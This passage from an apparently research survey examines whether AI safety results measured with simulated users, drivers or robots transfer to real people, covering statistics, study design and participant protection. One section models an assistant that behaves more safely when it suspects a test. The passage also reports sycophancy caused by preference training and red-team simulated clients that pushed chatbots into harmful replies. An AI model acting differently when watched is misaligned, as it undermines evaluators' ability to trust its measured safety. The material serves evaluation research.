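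Clinicians helped write the questions and checked the list of invented people. In an earlier study that Belli and colleagues cite, clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations agreed with one another at 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model judge agreed with them at least as well. This agreement supports the model's ratings, but it doesn't show that people in crisis write like the simulated users. The clinicians also rated realism, but Belli and colleagues advise caution about those ratings because clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people write to chatbots differently.

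The share of at-risk users a chatbot misses could depend heavily on how directly they reveal their risk. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 95% of plain statements about suicide and 60% of indirect ones. It would miss 12% of simulated users if 80% of them speak plainly, but almost 30% of real users if only 30% of them do. VERA-MH includes simulated users who disclose less, but its designers assigned most traits at random and independently of each other. The mix therefore doesn't represent any real population, and a score from it doesn't estimate how often the chatbot would fail real users.

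Other checks of simulated patients support narrower conclusions. For *TherapyGym* (2026), one person correctly matched 40 out of 40 simulated conversations to the profiles behind them, which shows that the simulator follows its profile. Two physicians reviewed 32 simulated consultations for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) and found them plausible and consistent with the medical records. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) reports that simulated patients reproduced the clinical content of human dialogue well but differed in style and emotion. The humans in that comparison were also playing patients.

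Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, asked 30 mental-health professionals and trainees to interview four simulators. The participants rated the researchers' own simulator highest for authenticity (4.6 out of 5) but lower than the best rival for staying in role (3.9 against 4.5). The researchers then used their simulator to play 42 vulnerable users in long conversations with three chatbots. GPT-4o gave the riskiest responses overall and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, and some responses reinforced the users' harmful reasoning. The failures resembled ones that psychologists had found by playing such users themselves. Li and colleagues say that their safety estimates depend on how valid the simulator is, and that the findings still need to be tested in real interactions.

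A failure with a simulated user matters because the chatbot could write the same harmful reply to a person. A pass is much weaker evidence, since real users may say things that no simulated user said. Failure rates can also overstate the risk to real users when the simulated users are hostile by design. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly revised simulated clients' messages to make the chatbot do something harmful, and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts with every model. Few real clients would push a chatbot that way.

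Simulated patients are also supposed to show whether harm builds up over time. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) ran 369 therapy sessions with simulated patients who had alcohol use disorder, and tracked states such as hopelessness during each conversation. They argue that human role-players can't reveal this kind of harm because the conversation doesn't really affect them. That is true, but the conversation doesn't affect a simulated patient either. The simulated patient's "hopelessness" is a number that a model updates, so a rise in it is a prediction that someone has to check against real patients.

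Studying existing conversations would partly avoid the ethical problem. The VERA-MH judge can score real transcripts as well as simulated ones, so a company with its users' consent could compare the two failure rates without exposing anyone to a new risk, although transcripts don't show what happened to people afterward.

### Assistants that recognize simulated users

All of these comparisons could also be misleading because the assistant behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. Simulated users' messages contain plenty of clues. In early versions of VERA-MH, simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their state of mind between asterisks. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions to prevent this, but the customer-service results show that simulated users' messages still differ from real people's in length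 and politeness.

Suppose an assistant fails at rate $f$ when it takes the user for a real person and at a lower rate $g$ when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share $q_P$ of simulated conversations and $q_H$ of real ones, then

$$C(\text{agent}, H) - C(\text{agent}, P) = (q_P - q_H)(f - g),$$

where $C$ is the failure rate with people $H$ or simulated users $P$. With $f = 10\%$, $g = 2\%$, $q_P = 0.8$ and $q_H = 0.1$, the assistant fails in 3.6% of simulated conversations and 9.2% of real ones. This happens even if the simulated users ask for exactly the same things as people do.

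More realistic simulators would shrink the gap by making $q_P$ and $q_H$ more alike. In the study by Matos and colleagues, 15 people who tried to tell simulated patients from real ones were right only 55% of the time. If half the conversations were real, that accuracy corresponds to a difference of 0.1 between $q_P$ and $q_H$, which would reduce the gap in the example from 5.6 percentage points to 0.8. However, a language model may detect patterns that human readers miss.

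The 2026 studies show that simulated users can often be told apart from people, but not how much this changes an assistant's behavior. The comparisons can't separate the effect of users' requests from the effect of their style, because both changed together. A test that could do so would keep the information in each message the same and vary only the clues that a machine wrote it.

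## How to measure the safety gap

Few studies have counted the same harmful event with both simulated partners and real people, so we usually cannot tell how much of an agent's safety carried over. A developer with a trained agent, a simulated partner and some volunteers could measure this directly. Volunteers could drive the other car at the junction in a driving simulator, so that a crash would injure nobody.

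### A measurement procedure

1. Name the convention and the harmful event. At the junction, the convention is who goes first and the event is a collision. Someone watching a recording should be able to apply the definition without knowing whether the partner was a person. Zorzi and colleagues write such events as cost functions, which could, for instance, give 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else.
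2. Decide which encounters count. An agent that never enters the junction never crashes, so the developer should also record how often it takes part.
3. Fix the agent and the task. Every partner should meet the same saved version of the agent, in the same starting situations and with the same time limit.
4. Swap only the partner. Run each starting situation once with the simulated partner and once with a person. Repeating the human half with different people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* did for its User-Sim Index, shows how much two human results differ from each other.
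5. Keep participants blind to which agent they are meeting, and vary the order, because people learn as they go.
6. Test a baseline agent in the same way, such as one trained by plain self-play. If people crash more often with every agent, the task may simply be harder with people.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure to measure preferences. They had 530 people from 52 countries chat with four assistants side by side. The assistants appeared in random positions, with labels such as "Model A" that changed between rounds. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the assistants, but they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than a baseline based on people's own consistency. A reply's position on the screen also influenced them more than it influenced real participants.

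The study also shows why ratings can't replace measuring the harmful event itself. People preferred the assistants with extra training on human preferences, but that training had also made the assistants more sycophantic.

### Level, benefit and ranking

Let $r$ be an agent's harm rate, the share of encounters in which the harmful event happens, and let $b$ be the same rate for the baseline agent. Three quantities describe how well safety transfers:

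- The level gap is $r_{\text{human}} - r_{\text{proxy}}$.
- The surviving benefit is the share of the improvement over the baseline that remains with people:

$$\frac{b_{\text{human}} - r_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{proxy}} - r_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

- The rank agreement is the share of pairs of agents that the simulated and human tests put in the same order.

These are plain definitions, not an established standard. The invented crash rates below come from three separate tests, each with its own baseline.

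| Test | Agent | With simulated drivers | With people | Level gap (percentage points) | Surviving benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0 | |
| 1 | A | 1.0% | 1.9% | +0.9 | 10% |
| 2 | Baseline | 6.0% | 14.0% | +8.0 | |
| 2 | B | 2.0% | 10.0% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 3 | Baseline | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0 | |
| 3 | C | 1.0% | 1.5% | +0.5 | 88% |
| 3 | D | 1.2% | 1.3% | +0.1 | 97% |
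| 3 | E | 1.4% | 1.1% | −0.3 | 108% |

Agent A's training halved crashes with simulated drivers but barely changed them with people. Its level gap is still less than one point, so a small level gap is not evidence that the safety gains from training transfer to people.

Training lowers Agent B's crash rate by four percentage points both in simulation and with people, but the agent still crashes in one in ten encounters with people. Measuring the benefit in points also makes it seem to transfer better than it does, since training cut crashes by two thirds in simulation but by only 29% with people.

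Agents C, D and E have small gaps and keep nearly all of their benefit. But people crash least with E and most with C, the reverse of the simulated order, so a developer who relied on simulation would release C, the worst of the three. The rank agreement among these agents is zero. Adding the baseline raises it to 50%, because every trained agent beats the baseline in both tests. Including a few obviously bad agents in a study can therefore make its simulator look good at ranking.

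It is safest to publish the four underlying rates along with any summary. The surviving benefit is meaningless when the agent was hardly better than the baseline in simulation, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

### ManiGuard: ranking robots and estimating their risk

Robotics offers an example of how these measures can give different results. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms on household tasks in simulation and on a physical robot. It counted safety violations, such as toppling an object, separately from task success. No people worked with the robots, so the comparison tests simulated physics, not simulated partners.

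The study compared three robot policies on two tasks, taking an object from a crowded table and opening a drawer. Each task had a standard and an altered version, making twelve combinations of policy and setting. The study tested each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the robot. The table shows how closely the simulated and physical rates moved together across the twelve combinations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

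| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without a violation | 0.88 |
| Violation rate | 0.09 |

Simulation correctly ranked the three policies on success without a violation in all four settings, but a policy can score higher on this combined measure just by being better at the task. On violations alone, the ranking was unreliable because physical tests confirmed only two of simulation's six orderings. Peng and colleagues' conclusion that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is, therefore holds only for the combined measure.

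Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. In 30 attempts, a policy that violates the rules 10% of the time on average could easily show a rate anywhere from 0% to 20%. The scoring also differed, since an automatic monitor judged the simulated attempts and a human operator judged the physical ones. The simulator still helped find kinds of failure. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the robot.

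ManiGuard also shows why the developer needs to record how often an agent takes part. Before extra training, the policies committed no violation in 78% to 83% of simulated attempts. In half to four fifths of those clean attempts, the robot never touched any of the relevant objects. The overall violation rate is

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{takes part}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{takes part}).$$

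Training on safe demonstrations made one policy less likely to commit a violation when it took part. But the policy also took part much more often, so its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that the training made the policy more dangerous.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose 73 people each meet an agent once, as in Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked study, and no harmful event happens. If the true harm rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{73}$. This is still 5% when $r$ is 4%, so 73 harmless encounters can't rule out a harm rate of one in 25. By the same 5% standard, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 harmless encounters, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995.

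Comparing two agents takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\big]}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

encounters. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their drivers among recorded people, plain self-play had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of scenes, and the best of the drivers anchored to human data had them in 0.6%. They could detect this difference easily because they replayed 10,000 scenes. With live drivers, the same difference would take roughly 920 encounters per agent.

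Even 920 encounters per agent, enough to show that some benefit survives, would give only a rough estimate of how much. Suppose the safer driver keeps its whole advantage of 1.5 percentage points with real people. The margin of error on the difference measured with people would be about 1 point either way, so the estimated surviving benefit could be anything from about 30% to 170%. Narrowing this range to between 80% and 120% would take about 11,300 encounters per agent.

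These figures assume that every encounter is independent. If each participant has several, a reckless driver may cause several of the crashes, and the later ones add less information. With $m$ encounters per person, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)c,$$

where $c$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. With ten encounters each and a correlation of 0.05, the 920 encounters become about 1,330. Having everyone meet both agents equally often recovers some of this loss, because a reckless driver then counts against both.

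The analysis also has to treat people, not encounters, as the units. In Fukushima and colleagues' Hanabi study, two people supplied more than half of the human plays with AI partners. The researchers therefore calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole participants, and also reported results that gave each participant equal weight.

Small samples are common in robotics too. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) that most studies test a robot in only 20 to 40 physical trials. If a robot hurt someone in one trial in 20 on average, there would still be a 36% chance of no injuries in 20 trials.

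### Getting more from each encounter

Measuring near misses is one way to learn more from a small study. Every trip through the junction has a closest distance between the cars, or a shortest time to collision, and these vary even when nobody crashes. The convention gap in Hanabi similarly uses the risk of every play, not just the lives lost.

Near misses are useful only if they predict harm, and the relationship may differ between simulated partners and people. A person who notices danger late may brake hard and turn a likely crash into a near miss. A simulated driver that never brakes hard would have more crashes for the same number of near misses. The developer should check how well near misses predict crashes for each kind of partner, even if that requires older accident data.

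Another option is to stage rare situations deliberately, as unit tests do, but with real people. Suppose one driver in 50 approaches the junction while reading a phone, and the agent crashes only with those drivers. The developer could ask participants to read messages while they drive in the simulator. If 100 such encounters produce 30 crashes, the estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.6\%,$$

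with a margin of error of about 0.18 percentage points. Reaching that precision with ordinary encounters would take about 7,000 of them.

This estimate depends on the figure of one driver in 50, which has to come from observing real traffic. If the true figure is one in 20, the crash rate is 1.5%. People who read messages because a researcher asked them to may also be more alert than people who do so by habit. Researchers can't stage a danger they haven't thought of, so a study should include some ordinary encounters as well.

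Developers can also test with several held-out simulators before involving people. Tests by Suh and colleagues showed how this can expose an assistant that depends on one simulated user. *HAS-Bench* (2026) kept the agent, the judge and a set of 60 tasks fixed and changed only the model that played the human participant. Letting the simulated person take part improved results with every model, but by different amounts. Those results measured task performance. In a safety test, agreement among simulators would be some evidence about the direction of an effect but not its size, and it would not reveal errors the simulators share.

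### Combining simulated and human trials

Even an accurate simulator can give misleading results when simulated trials replace human ones. The substitution is tempting because simulated trials cost almost nothing and researchers can run thousands of them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which a model's predictions were 90% accurate. Using them in place of human data biased the estimate by about 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time.

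Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. The developer runs $n$ situations with both a person and the simulated partner, and $N$ more with the simulated partner alone. Let $\bar Y$ be the harm rate with people in the $n$ shared situations, $\bar f_{\text{shared}}$ the harm rate with the simulated partner in those same situations, and $\bar f_{\text{extra}}$ the simulated rate in the $N$ others. In the version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the estimated harm rate with people is

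$$\hat r_{\text{human}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{extra}} - \bar f_{\text{shared}}\big).$$

The estimate ignores the simulator when $\lambda = 0$ and is the original method when $\lambda = 1$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the simulator is biased.

Suppose people crash in 8 of 200 situations at the junction (4.0%), and the simulated driver crashes in 3 of the same 200 (1.5%). In 10,000 other situations, the simulated driver crashes 2.0% of the time. The 200 situations were therefore slightly easier than usual, at least for the simulated driver. With $\lambda = 1$ the corrected estimate is

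$$4.0 + (2.0 - 1.5) = 4.5\%.$$

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The situations tested with people are a random sample from the same pool as the others.
- The developer didn't use the human results to build or tune the simulator.
- The participants behave like the people who will eventually meet the agent.
- The encounters are independent, or the analysis accounts for repeated encounters with the same person.
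- The sample contains enough harmful events for the usual margin of error to be valid.

How much human testing this saves depends on whether the simulated and human results go together from one situation to the next. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method called control variates. With the best weight, the variance of their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

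where $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the variance of the human results and $\rho$ is their correlation with the simulated results in the same situations. With plenty of simulated trials, the number of human encounters falls by a share of about $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the 920 encounters per agent to about 175, but a correlation of 0.5 would only cut them to about 690.

High correlations are hard to reach for rare events. Suppose people and simulated drivers each crash in 2% of situations. If the simulated driver crashes in half of the situations where people crash, the correlation is 0.49 and the method needs 24% fewer human encounters. If it crashes in only a tenth of them, the reduction is less than 1%. A simulator with the same crash rate as people can therefore be almost useless for this purpose if it crashes in different situations.

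Experiments show a similar pattern. Badithela and colleagues combined 60 physical trials of a robot arm with hundreds or thousands of simulated ones. This saved more than 25% of the physical trials when the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.72, more than 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was close to zero. People are harder to predict than objects. In a study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 answers from language models to 10,000 human answers to moral dilemmas was only as informative as having 11,275 human answers. None of these studies estimated how often an agent harms a human partner.

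A developer can sometimes raise the correlation by replacing the simulated crash with a better predictor of the real result. Luo and colleagues train a model to make this prediction from the simulated measurements and features of the situation. At the junction, the closest distance in simulation might predict human crashes better than simulated crashes do. The developer has to train this model on separate data, so some of the paired encounters can't be used in the estimate.

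A small pilot study can show whether prediction-powered inference is worth using. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human trials needed, and they reduce to the standard sample-size formulas when the predictions carry no information.

The method is weakest when harm is very rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that a related method, which chooses which cases to check, produced intervals that missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. This can happen in the extreme case where neither the people nor the simulated partner has a crash in the 200 shared situations, because the usual formula then assigns the correction no uncertainty and gives a falsely narrow margin. The developer should then use the limit from the human encounters alone, which is about 1.5% for 200 encounters without a crash. Luo and colleagues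 also caution that an average doesn't replace separate tests of extreme cases and known failures.

### Protecting the participants

A test large enough to detect harm may also cause some. At a harm rate of 2%, an experiment with 920 encounters would produce about 18 harmful events, which is acceptable in a driving simulator but not on a road. Developers usually expose people in stages, for example first in a driving simulator, then on a closed track with trained drivers at low speed, and then in light traffic with a safety driver on board. Before each new stage, the developer should set the harm rate that the previous stage has to rule out.

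Low-stakes substitutes make the early stages of testing possible. Losing a life in a game can stand in for a crash, and a booking in a fake database for a real one. But people may take more risks when a crash can't hurt them, or pay less attention to a booking they will never use. The results are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often they will cause harm. Even the comparison could change if people trust one agent more once the stakes are real.

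Each stage also needs a rule for stopping early. For minor but unwelcome harms, the test might stop at the third event within the first 50 encounters. This rule would stop the test 89% of the time if the true rate is 10%, but only 1.4% of the time if it is 1%. A single serious injury should stop any test. Researchers who keep checking the results and stop when they look convincing will too often find differences between agents that don't exist. Badithela and colleagues mention sequential methods that remain valid no matter when the test stops.

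Blinding can conflict with informed consent, especially when researchers stage a dangerous situation. Participants don't need to know which agent they will meet or when something will go wrong, but they should know what kinds of things could happen and that they can leave at any time. Researchers can explain the rest in a conversation afterward. This explanation matters most in studies of assistants, because a participant who received bad medical advice might otherwise act on it later.

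People who agree to take part in a study may also differ from those who will meet the agent. Kirk and colleagues recruited widely and paid £12 an hour, but their recruitment pool was still disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. Suppose 90% of a study's participants are experienced drivers, who crash with the agent 1% of the time, and 10% are beginners, who crash 6% of the time. The study's overall crash rate will be 1.5%, but if half of the drivers on the road are beginners, the rate there will be 3.5%.

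Reweighting the groups corrects this if the study recorded which participants were beginners and included enough of them. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that combines reweighting with a model's predictions and stays valid if either part is correct. Neither method helps with people the study left out, such as children or drunk drivers. Simulating these people is a poor substitute for studying them, because language models tend to be less accurate for groups poorly represented in their training data, and there would be no human results to correct the models' errors.
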